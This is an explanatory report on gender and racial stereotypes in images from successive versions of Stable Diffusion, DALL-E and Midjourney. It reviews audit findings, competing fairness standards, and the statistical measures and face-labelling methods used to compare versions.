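# Demographic stereotypes in text-to-image models: what changed across versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney

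## What is a text-to-image model, and what changes in a new version?

A text-to-image model is a neural network trained to turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known families are Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, whose trained network anyone can download; OpenAI's DALL-E and the image models that have since replaced it; and Midjourney, from the company of the same name. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported that the company's image models alone were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week.

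A prompt is under-specified if it asks for a person without stating gender, race or nationality. For example, "a photo of a judge" gives only an occupation and a medium. A photograph of a face can't leave gender and skin colour open, so the model has to supply an apparent gender, a skin colour and an age. It also has to supply a setting, which can be suggested by details such as a wig for London or a gavel for the United States. Gender and race are called "apparent" here because the judge in the picture doesn't exist and has no real identity. They are labels that a human rater or a face-classifying program gives to the image afterwards.

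Models also fill in unstated details when an image contains no people. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a kitchen", 50 times each, and then for kitchens in North America, Asia and Africa. They measured how similar the sets of images were using CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers. In all three versions, the kitchens with no stated location were most similar to the North American ones and least similar to the African ones.

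### From words to a picture

Stable Diffusion uses a process called diffusion, and its developers train it in two stages. In the first, a network learns to compress an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and to rebuild the image from it. Version 1.5 shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, which takes much less computing to process.

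In the second stage the developers mix random noise into the latents of the training images and train another network, the U-Net, to estimate the noise. The mixing rule that Wu and colleagues set out is, in slightly simplified notation:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step t rises. When a_t is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the clean latent plus 0.6 times the noise. By the last step, the mixture is almost all noise.

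The caption comes in through a text encoder, a separate trained network that turns words into numbers. The U-Net receives those numbers together with the noisy latent, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

This is the squared difference between the real noise ε and the network's estimate ε_θ, which is based on the noisy latent, the step and the encoded caption c. The formula has no term for who should appear in the image. The caption makes the noise easier to estimate. If it contains the word "judge", a dark shape under the noise is probably a robe, and the face above it probably resembles the faces of other judges in the training pictures.

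To make a new picture, the software reverses the process. It starts from pure noise, encodes the prompt, and uses the U-Net to remove a little noise at a time until the remaining latent fits the prompt. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels.

The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt produces a different judge when the seed changes. Older versions of Midjourney pick a seed at random from 0 to 4,294,967,295 unless the user sets one, according to the company's *Legacy Features* page. A single picture of a white male judge is therefore not evidence of a stereotype. Finding one requires comparing images from many seeds, which is why Wu and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt from each version in their tests of bias. Even 50 is a fairly small sample. If the true share of women were one half, the share in a sample that size would typically be off by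 about seven percentage points through chance alone.

OpenAI moved at least partly away from diffusion models in March 2025. In an addendum to the system card (a safety report) for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) contrasted DALL-E, a diffusion model, with the new "4o image generation", an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

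How far newer models moved away from diffusion is less clear. A sample image in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, feeding a diffusion stage. The AI newsletter Interconnects called a similar arrangement the best guess about GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation* classed OpenAI's next model, GPT Image 1.5, as a hybrid too, and Midjourney V8 as pure diffusion. OpenAI declined to say what kind of model ChatGPT Images 2.0 is, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*.

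This difference probably matters less for stereotypes than for spelling or counting objects. OpenAI trained its 2025 model on online images and text, so the new design still has to use what such material contains to fill in the details that a prompt like "a photo of a judge" leaves out.

### The model and the product around it

Most people use an image model through a product, which combines the model with the filters, prompt-rewriting software and settings that a company puts around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several such layers. A language model first checks the request against company policy and can refuse it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then inspects the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image before the user sees it.

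Some layers do more than block content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason over a basic prompt before the final picture appears. Given the prompt "a photo of a judge", such a layer could specify a gender or an ethnicity before the image model starts. Testing would be needed to find out whether it does. The tests in the two cards cover violence, sexual content, hate and other policy violations, and neither card reports who appears when a prompt leaves the person unspecified.

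Stable Diffusion has a similar but thinner division. Its safety checker compares finished images with a fixed set of forbidden concepts. Wu and colleagues point out that the checker runs independently of the image model and has no part in its training.

A company can try to reduce stereotypes by changing the network itself or the software around it. Retraining the network on more varied pictures affects its output wherever it is used. The company can instead add words to users' prompts, sometimes turning "a judge" into "a Black woman judge". This changes the pictures but not the network, so anyone who uses the network without the rewriting may still get the old stereotypes.

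The layers also make faults harder to trace. Interconnects gives the example of systems that drew elephants after a user had asked for none. One program rewrote the prompt and another drew the image, so it was difficult to tell which had gone wrong. The same difficulty arises when a system produces a stereotyped image of a judge.

A single model can also have more than one name. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) announced one model as "ChatGPT Images" in the app and "GPT Image 1.5" in the API, the interface programmers use to send requests. A researcher who tests through the API and another who types into the chat window may be testing different systems, even when both report the same model name.

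### What a new version changes

A new version number can mean an update to an existing model or a nearly complete replacement. Midjourney's *Version*, the company's guide to its releases, likens a version to a software update. Some releases fit that description, such as the one in *Version 8.2*, which announced work on aesthetics, image quality and personalization. Others replaced nearly everything. Version 4, in November 2022, had a new codebase and architecture, and the company introduced the first V8 as "an entirely new model".

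Stable Diffusion is the easiest of the three families to inspect, though only in part. Stability AI trained version 1.5 on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images with English captions. It trained 2.1 on the larger LAION-5B, with adult content filtered out, and XL on proprietary data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Version 2.1 also used a larger CLIP text encoder than 1.5. The U-Net grew only from 860 million to 865 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) between 1.5 and 2.1, then tripled to 2.6 billion in XL.

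Developers can also keep the same pictures and rewrite the captions, which changes the words that the network ties to each picture. After the main training, they can tune a model on human preferences. Midjourney told users in *V8.1 Updates* that their image ratings were helping it to improve V8.2. Raters who prefer a certain kind of face could shift the faces that everyone gets, although nobody asked them about gender or race. A company can also quickly change how it rewrites prompts, without releasing a new model.

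Midjourney users must unlock a personalization profile, which reflects their taste, before they can use V8.1. Two people who type the same prompt may therefore get different sorts of pictures, so auditors have to state which settings they used.

Several of these parts usually change at once. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the training images, the filter and the text encoder all changed, so a difference in how the two versions depict judges cannot be attributed to any one of them. A particular fault can shrink when a developer targets it. Wu and colleagues ran 1,334 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe images, ten times each, and the average share of unsafe results fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in 2.1 and 11.3% in XL. They attribute the drop to filtering, though for XL this is an inference because Stability AI did not publish the details. The release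 statements for the later versions did not make clear whether Stability AI had done anything comparable about social bias.

The main versions are these:

| Version | Released | How it makes images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 20, 2022 | Diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 7, 2022 | Diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 26, 2023 | Diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | Diffusion |
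| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | Diffusion |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | Diffusion |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | Diffusion |
| 4o image generation | March 25, 2025 | Autoregressive, perhaps with a diffusion stage |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 16, 2025 | Hybrid, according to The Decoder |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 21, 2026 | OpenAI declined to say |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 8, 2026 | Not stated at launch |
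| Midjourney V6 | December 20, 2023 | Diffusion |
| Midjourney V6.1 | July 30, 2024 | Diffusion |
| Midjourney V7 | April 3, 2025 | Diffusion |
| Midjourney V8.0 Alpha | March 17, 2026 | Diffusion |
| Midjourney V8.1 | April 30, 2026 | Diffusion |

The exact dates for Stable Diffusion come from Wu and colleagues, and OpenAI and Midjourney published the others. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-Image-2.6, to programmers on November 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

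A release date does not always show which version people were using. Midjourney released V7 in April 2025 but kept V6.1 as the default until June 16. Anyone who tested "Midjourney" in May 2025 without choosing a version was testing V6.1.

Companies also retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set May 12, 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. OpenAI later scheduled API access to end on December 1, 2026 for GPT Image 1.5 and on February 10, 2027 for GPT Image 2, the API model of the 2.0 generation. Researchers can still run a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to check an audit from 2022. For the closed models, the published audits may be the only record of the images the public once got.

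### Stereotype and bias

In this report, a demographic stereotype is a systematic link in the images between a role, trait or setting and a gender, racial, ethnic or national group. A link is systematic if it holds over many seeds. For example, when Wu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a poor person, the images tended to show people who looked Asian, which they had not seen in the earlier versions.

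Representational bias exists when a group appears more or less often than it would under a stated standard, such as equal shares for every group or the official figures for who holds a job. For eight of the ten occupations that Wu and colleagues tested, every image from Stable Diffusion XL showed the same gender, compared with only two occupations in version 1.5.

Presentational bias concerns how a model depicts a group's members when they appear, such as whether they are smiling or stern, well dressed or ragged, in a mansion or a shack. When Wu and colleagues asked for an African man and his house, the models tended to draw scenes of poverty. Counting faces would not detect this bias, since the man appears every time, as requested. The two biases can also change independently. For example, a new version might draw many more African judges and still put every African homeowner in front of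 a shack.

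## What did the first audits find?

When OpenAI first let outsiders try DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it admitted in a risk document that the model's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes" (quoted in Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, 2022). The document's examples of occupational stereotypes showed only white-looking men for "CEO", and women for "nurse" and "personal assistant".

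Researchers outside the company measured how common such stereotypes were by generating many pictures from under-specified prompts, estimating each demographic group's share of the people shown, and comparing those shares with a standard. Most early audits used official job figures (the workforce standard), usually from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, rather than equal shares for every group (parity).

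Cho, Zala and Bansal posted *DALL-Eval*, one of the first audits, in February 2022, before Stable Diffusion existed. They later added Stable Diffusion to their tests, which also covered two other open models, minDALL-E and Karlo. Their prompts took the form "a person who works as a nurse". All three models drew more men than women overall, and Stable Diffusion and Karlo tied particular jobs to one gender more strongly than minDALL-E did.

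### Traits, jobs and household objects

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with everyday language. They generated 100 images for each of ten descriptions of a person and ten occupations, using prompts that began "a photo of the face of".

For "an attractive person", the model drew faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. "A poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. Every face for "a person cleaning" had stereotypically feminine features. Bianchi and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and published ten random examples for each prompt, so most of their findings on traits have no percentages. They also argued that some prompts have no harmless answer,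 because drawing the face of "a poor person" requires assuming what poverty looks like.

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) measured how often DALL-E 2 depicted men and women when prompted with personality traits. They generated 50 images per prompt and paid three crowd workers to label each one, keeping a label if at least two agreed. Every person generated for "intelligent", "rational" or "strong-minded" looked male. For "affectionate", "warm" and "sensitive", women were at least as common as men.

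Bianchi and colleagues labeled the generated pictures of occupations automatically. They used CLIP to encode photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the encodings for each group. They then gave each generated picture the label of the group with the nearest average. This method labeled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. It labeled all of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as female.

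The method may exaggerate the extremes, because it has no "unclear" category and because CLIP encodes the whole picture, so a uniform or background common to all the pictures of a job could push them towards the same average. But the human raters in Naik and Nushi's study saw similar extremes. Nearly all the nurses and housekeepers from Stable Diffusion's first version looked female, and almost none of DALL-E 2's CEOs and computer programmers did. The share of women was within five percentage points of the official figure for only seven of 43 occupations in Stable Diffusion and eight in DALL-E 2.

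Naik and Nushi also found that women's share of the images for each job correlated with their share of that job's workforce, at 0.87 for Stable Diffusion and 0.84 for DALL-E 2. The models therefore ordered the jobs from most male to most female roughly as the workforce does, but a high correlation is weak evidence that the shares themselves are right. If women's real shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that drew only men for every job with a male majority and only women for the rest would also have a correlation of about 0.87.

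Bianchi and colleagues found that images of household objects defaulted to North American versions, a pattern Wu and colleagues later measured in kitchens. With no location in the prompt, 96% of the kitchens, 99% of the front doors and all of the backyards were closest to the North American set of images. Naik and Nushi compared pictures of events in twelve countries. In both models, the pictures with no stated country were closest to those for Australia, Germany and the United States, and furthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea.

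### Measuring diversity without labelling faces

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) objected to sorting generated faces into fixed categories, since appearance doesn't establish even a real person's gender or ethnicity. They looked for a way to measure diversity without assigning a gender or ethnicity to each face.

To create a set of reference pictures, the researchers combined four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person") with 17 options for ethnicity, including no mention of it, in prompts such as "photo portrait of a Black woman at work". The 68 combinations produced 2,040 pictures across Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. A program built to answer questions about images converted each picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the lists into 24 groups of similar pictures. The groups have no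 identity labels, and the researchers know only which prompts produced the pictures in each one.

The same three systems then generated pictures of people in 146 occupations, and the authors matched each new picture to one of the 24 groups. They report 210 pictures of laboratory technicians from each system. If every occupation had that many, the full set would be about 92,000 pictures, far more than in any other audit described here.

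One group contained 40.1% of the job pictures. Its reference pictures came mainly from prompts that specified a man or left gender unstated, and that specified a white person or left ethnicity unstated, so pictures of an unspecified "person" tended to look like pictures of a white man. The four groups in which the word "woman" was prominent together contained 25.5% of the job pictures.

Luccioni and colleagues next ranked the occupations by the percentage of American workers in each who are women and divided the list into fifths. The table compares that percentage with the percentage of pictures in the groups associated with "woman".

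| Occupations | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed close to the real share of women in jobs dominated by either gender, but too few women in more mixed jobs. DALL-E 2 showed too few women in all of these groups, even in jobs that women dominate. Some of this is a general tilt towards men, which is a different fault from linking particular jobs to particular genders, although a model can have both.

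The difference is clearer for race. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, where they make up 22.1% of the workforce, 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures fell into groups associated with "Black", compared with 4.5% of DALL-E 2's. In the fifth with the fewest Black workers (4.7%), the figures were 6.6% and 3.9%. DALL-E 2's share hardly changed with the occupation, so its main fault on this measure was drawing few Black people in any of them.

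These percentages are approximate because the groups mix identities. For example, some "woman" groups also contain many pictures from "non-binary person" prompts. As a check, the researchers ran a captioning program over the job pictures and counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Women accounted for 38% of these captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2, while they made up 47% of workers. The systems ranked in the same order as in the table.

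The captions also revealed some errors that a stereotype wouldn't predict. Averaged over the three systems, women's share was more than 50 percentage points below the official figure for clerks, data entry keyers and real estate brokers. A gap that large is possible only if women hold most of those jobs, so the models mostly showed men in jobs usually held by women.

### Pay, prestige and crime

In June 2023 Bloomberg News published an analysis of Stable Diffusion. The reporters generated 300 faces for each of 14 jobs, according to *Stable Biases*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Seven jobs were stereotypically high-paying, such as lawyer and engineer, and seven were stereotypically low-paying, such as janitor, fast-food worker and teacher. The reporters also used prompts related to crime, and generated more than 5,000 images in total.

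Two of the reporters, Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, described the results in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023). In Stable Diffusion's images, lighter-skinned men filled the well-paid jobs. Women and people with darker skin were more common in the badly paid ones, and darker skin was also more common in images for crime-related prompts. Women appeared in about nine of the 300 pictures of judges, or 3%, compared with 34% of judges in the United States, a gap too large to be chance. Bass cautioned that American job figures are an imperfect comparison because Stable Diffusion's training images come from all over the world.

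Bianchi and colleagues' data on cooks and chefs supports the link between skin colour and prestige. American cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but chefs earn nearly twice as much. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew most of the cooks as non-white and most of the chefs as white. If it had only exaggerated the real difference between the two jobs, it would have drawn a larger share of cooks than chefs as white. This is only one pair of jobs, but Naik and Nushi also found white people heavily under-represented among housekeepers and childcare workers in both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

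The link between gender and status is weaker than Bloomberg's 14 jobs suggest. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) prompted three models with "a portrait of" followed by each of the 1,016 job titles in O\*NET, a US database of jobs. They generated four images per job with Midjourney and two each with DALL-E 2 and a variant of Stable Diffusion, about 8,000 in all. They used two face-analysis programs to label the images, Face++ for gender and DeepFace for race.

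The shortage of women in Midjourney's and Stable Diffusion's pictures was slightly worse for jobs that need little training than for those that need a lot. Women outnumbered men in DALL-E 2's pictures of the jobs that need the most training, such as pharmacist and lawyer. The pattern is similar in the real workforce, where women hold 39% of the jobs at the lowest level of training and 59% at the highest. A list of low-paid jobs will look more female if it includes more jobs like fast-food worker than jobs like floor sander.

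The audits agree that men dominated certain prestigious jobs, such as judge, CEO and software developer, and that women dominated care and domestic work, such as nursing and housekeeping. The images also showed mostly white people in well-paid jobs, while darker skin was more common in low-paid jobs and in Stable Diffusion's crime-related images. But the audits don't support a general rule that the models put men in high-status jobs and women in low-status ones. In Naik and Nushi's test, for example, Stable Diffusion showed a larger share of women in the stereotypically male jobs of pilot and police officer than the American workforce has.

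### Smiles and age

The audits also found bias in how the generators portrayed men and women. With each of the three generators, the women in the pictures that Zhou and colleagues collected looked younger than the men on average, smiled more and scored higher for happiness, while the men scored higher for neutral expressions and anger. They cite psychological research in which people judged smiling faces to be less dominant, and they worry that such pictures make women seem less competent, but they didn't test this with viewers. Face-analysis software can also be biased about which faces look happy, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

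Another study, summarised in *The Digital Mirror* (2025), examined more than 15,000 DALL-E 2 images of people at work. In female-dominated occupations, the women smiled and tilted their heads downwards more often than the men. *The Digital Mirror* also reports the results of *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023), which compared DALL-E 2, Midjourney V3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. All three models tended to generate young people and produced noticeably few images of darker-skinned women.

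### Where the three families differed

The audits agreed much less about which family was worst. These are the shares of women they reported:

| Audit and prompts | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues, 146 jobs, by caption | 38% (version 1.4), 33% (version 2) | 20% | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1,016 jobs | 35% (Realistic Vision variant) | 42% | 23% |
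| Naik and Nushi, the single prompt "person" | 66% (version 1) | 30% | Not tested |

DALL-E 2 had the smallest share of women in one study of jobs and the largest in another. Differences in design could explain this. Luccioni and colleagues asked for one worker at a time, while Zhou and colleagues used O\*NET's job titles, which are plural ("dishwashers"), and this makes pictures of groups more likely. The studies also used different lists of jobs and different programs to identify women. Zhou and colleagues had only two pictures per job, which is enough to estimate an overall average but too few to show much about any single occupation.

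Their comparison with the workforce weights occupations inconsistently. The official figure of 46.8% women is a share of all workers, so common jobs weigh more, whereas the average over images gives every occupation the same weight. This could explain some of the gap between 46.8% and DALL-E 2's 42%, but it can't plausibly explain a figure as low as Midjourney's 23%.

Software around the model might be another reason. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for diversifying the people in images when a prompt doesn't specify their demographics. Bianchi and colleagues, who used DALL-E 2 after that, saw a range of skin tones and both genders in its pictures of occupations, though they gave no counts. Luccioni and colleagues used the model through its API and couldn't tell whether any software was altering their prompts or whether they were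 using the same model on different days.

The figures on race suggest that the fix did not work everywhere. Naik and Nushi, who also used the API, found no Black workers in DALL-E 2's images for 72% of occupations, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. Zhou and colleagues found that Black people made up 2% of the workers in DALL-E 2's images, compared with 12.6% of the American workforce.

The "Stable Diffusion" in that last study was Realistic Vision, a version that other developers had adapted for lifelike pictures. The classifier labeled more than half of the people in its images as Asian. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 popular models built on Stable Diffusion and found that diversity varied with how developers had adapted them, so the Realistic Vision result can't be assumed to apply to Stability AI's own releases.

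The main early figures for Midjourney come from Zhou and colleagues, who gave no version number. Of the three generators, Midjourney drew the fewest women, followed by Stable Diffusion and then DALL-E 2. But Midjourney also drew the most Black people, at 9%, compared with 5% for Stable Diffusion and 2% for DALL-E 2.

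## How can two versions be compared for stereotyping?

Suppose an old version of a model draws women in 4% of its pictures of engineers, and a new version draws them in 30%. Women hold 16% of engineering jobs in the United States, according to the official figures in Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Under parity the new version is much better, because it is 20 percentage points away from 50%, while the old version was 46 points away. Under the workforce standard the new version is slightly worse, because it draws 14 points too many women, while the old version drew 12 points too few.

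A change from 4% to 16% would have been an improvement under both standards. The standards conflict only when a version's share moves past the official figure toward one half, so the choice between them matters little while the pictures of a job are more lopsided than its workforce.

### Four standards and the case for each

Parity, meaning equal shares for each group, needs no outside data. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe a system in which a language model looks up demographic statistics for whatever a prompt describes. No such statistics exist for "a happy person", so the system uses equal shares of six skin types instead. Parity also avoids copying existing inequality into new pictures.

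Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed the research and found that most studies do not justify their targets, whether equal shares (parity) or real-world figures. They object that parity ignores how common each group is, and that a model can reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. Parity can also contradict the prompt. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), which presents a tool for adjusting who appears in generated images, gives the example of a user who wanted pictures of children doing science. The tool's parity option evened out age along with gender and race, which worked against the request for children. For race, the parity target also depends on how many groups are listed. Each group's share should be 16.7% of the pictures with six groups and 14.3% with seven.

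The workforce standard applies the broader view that a model should mirror the world. On this view, a picture of a job should give a realistic idea of who does it, and a company that trains a model should not decide what society ought to look like. Anyone can check the images against published workforce figures.

Zhou and colleagues point out that those figures may themselves reflect discrimination. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) give the example of American lawyers, 5% of whom are Black, and ask whether a model should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. Few users look at enough pictures to see a 5% minority. If a pupil asked a model that matched the 5% share for six pictures of a lawyer, there would be a 74% chance that none of the lawyers was Black.

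Some evidence suggests that such pictures influence people. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki ran four survey experiments for *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). Participants answered questions about each of six generated images, then an overall question. On all four overall questions, people who had seen images from a more inclusive variant of Stable Diffusion XL gave less biased answers than people who had seen no images. This counts against mirroring if the aim is to reduce stereotypes, though answers given straight after seeing six pictures are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

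Mirroring also requires choosing which statistics to mirror. *The Digital Mirror* grouped occupations using Finnish statistics, and some would fall into a different group in another country. Even within one country, a job title may not match a single statistical category. The US statistics have no entry for "cleaner", only janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. A model that drew women in 46% of its pictures of cleaners would match that average, but its share of women would be 17 points too high for janitors and 43 points too low for maids. Their figure for scientists, 48%, similarly combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%).

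A company with users everywhere might prefer the world's population as its standard. OpenAI used it for its July 2022 fix for DALL-E 2, which it said would make images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world’s population". Results can look very different under this standard. Of the three models that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from US census figures, partly because it drew so many people whom the classifier labeled Asian, but they note that this distribution is closer to the world's. But world population figures don't show who holds a particular job, and they fit badly when a prompt implies a place, as "a US senator" does.

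The remaining option is the user's own region. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) sets an eventual goal of making images from under-specified prompts "more localized" to the user's location, but denies that its data imply any single correct balance. With localized images, a user in Nairobi would not get American demographic proportions. However, the company would have to know or guess each user's location, and members of local minorities would seldom see anyone like themselves. Auditors would also have to repeat every test in each region, because a result from California would no longer describe what users get in Kenya.

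Nizam and Davis leave the choice of target to whoever uses a model, but ask them to declare it before measuring how far the pictures are from it. Smith and colleagues want studies that claim to have achieved fairness to also state in advance how large a gap is acceptable, given chance variation and labelling errors. Naik and Nushi used something close to this, a five-point band for women's share of each job. An auditor comparing two versions can report each one's distance from both parity and the makeup of the workforce. If both distances are smaller for the new version, it is closer to balance by either standard.

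### The measures

In the table, m is men's share of the pictures from one prompt, p is each group's share of the pictures, and q is the share that group should have under the chosen standard.

| Measure | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | m = men ÷ (men + women) | 0 to 1 |
| Distance from 50% | ∣m − 0.5∣ | 0 to 0.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation, N groups | (1/N) · Σ ∣p − 1/N∣ | 0 to 0.5 for two groups, 0 to 0.278 for six |
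| Workforce gap | women's share of pictures − women's share of the job | −1 to 1 |
| Total variation distance | ½ · Σ ∣p − q∣ | 0 to 1 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p · log₂ p | 0 to 1 for two groups |
| Mixed prompts | prompts that ever yield a second group ÷ all prompts | 0 to 1 |

With two genders, the mean absolute deviation equals the distance from 50%. Researchers report it on different scales, which can make similar results look different. If 90% of the people pictured are men, Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score" is 40, Wu and colleagues' mean absolute deviation is 0.40, and the "model bias score" in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is 0.80.

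None of the three scores shows the direction of an imbalance, so a job that switched from 90% men to 90% women would keep the same score. The scores also depend on the number of pictures. Even a perfectly balanced model rarely produces exactly ten men and ten women in 20 pictures. Its share of men would differ from 50% by an average of about nine percentage points with 20 pictures per prompt, six with 50 and four with 100. Low scores from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

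The workforce gap is negative when a model draws too few women. Gupta and Brown call it the "amplification gap", but a negative value is amplification only in jobs that men dominate. If 82% of social workers are women and a model draws women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, the gap is −60 points, and the model has reversed the real pattern. Total variation distance compares several groups at once. It equals the share of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group to match the standard exactly. Nizam and Davis instead add up the squared differences between p and q, which gives large errors more weight.

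Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict which group will appear in a picture. For two groups, it is 1 if each makes up half of the pictures and 0 if only one appears. An 18-to-2 split gives 0.47. OpenAI also sets the maximum at 1 for race, which requires dividing by the logarithm of the number of groups.

OpenAI measures the share of mixed prompts, which it calls the frequency of "heterogeneous outputs". It generates 20 pictures per prompt and counts the prompts in which at least one picture shows a group other than the most common one. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) reports the reverse, the percentage of prompts for which every picture falls into one category. Both measures are easy to understand but coarse, since 19 men and one woman count the same as ten of each. They also depend heavily on the number of pictures. A prompt that yields women 5% of the time has a 64% chance of counting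 as mixed after 20 pictures and a 92% chance after 50.

These measures all detect representational bias. To detect a kind of presentational bias, Mucher and colleagues converted each face into a list of numbers and compared the average similarity of faces within a group with the similarity between groups. In all three of their models, the pictures labeled Black resembled one another more than those of other racial groups did.

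### Balanced overall, stereotyped by job

If a model draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, and an auditor generates 100 pictures of each job, half of the 200 people will be men. The pooled distance from 50% is then 0 and the pooled entropy is 1, which are the best possible scores. But when each job is scored separately, the distance is 0.5, the entropy is 0, and neither prompt is mixed, all of which are the worst possible results.

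The workforce gap can be just as misleading when averaged. Women make up 16% of American engineers and 87% of nurses, so a model that shows every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman has gaps of −16 and +13 points. Their average is −1.5 points, which looks almost perfect. If the auditor drops the signs before averaging, the result is 14.5 points.

Real models show the same effect in a weaker form. In the test by Wu and colleagues, about 69% of the workers that Stable Diffusion XL drew were men, yet the mean deviation by job was 0.490 out of a possible 0.5. Two versions can also rank differently on the two calculations. In Gupta and Brown's data, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was closer to balance overall than version 1.5 but about as unbalanced job by job.

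If every job has the same number of pictures, the pooled distance cannot exceed the average distance by job. The difference between them measures how much male-leaning and female-leaning jobs cancel out. If the two are equal, no job leans the opposite way from the rest, and the model has at least a general tilt towards one gender.

### What an entropy of 0.17 means

OpenAI reported that, for prompts describing one person, DALL-E 3 drew 86% men and 14% women, with an entropy of 0.17. These numbers don't fit together if the entropy describes all the pictures pooled:

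−(0.86 · log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 · log₂ 0.14) ≈ 0.58

OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, since, according to the document, it computes shares for sets of pictures from the same prompt. Such an average can be far below the pooled figure, as with the engineers and nurses, where it was 0 instead of 1.

OpenAI's third figure is consistent with this reading. Only 35% of the prompts produced pictures of both genders. The other 65% have an entropy of 0, so the mixed ones must average about 0.49 for the overall average to be 0.17. That is roughly the entropy of 18 pictures of one gender and two of the other.

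If all the mixed prompts had leaned male with splits like that, they would have supplied only three or four points of women's 14% share. Most of the rest must have come from prompts that produced almost only women, perhaps one prompt in ten. So the chance of getting a woman was probably close to zero for most prompts and close to one for a few, rather than 14% for each.

### How reliable are the labels?

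All these measures depend on accurate labels. Wu and colleagues used two classifiers for gender, FairFace and MiVOLO, which agreed on 91.9% of the images. For race they used FairFace and DeepFace, which agreed on only 55.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 for gender and 0.41 for race. Two people labeled the images on which the classifiers disagreed, and a majority vote decided the final label. The researchers discarded images without a majority, 3.5% for gender and 6.7% for race. The final labels are better than the raw agreement suggests, but people had to help decide nearly half of the race labels.

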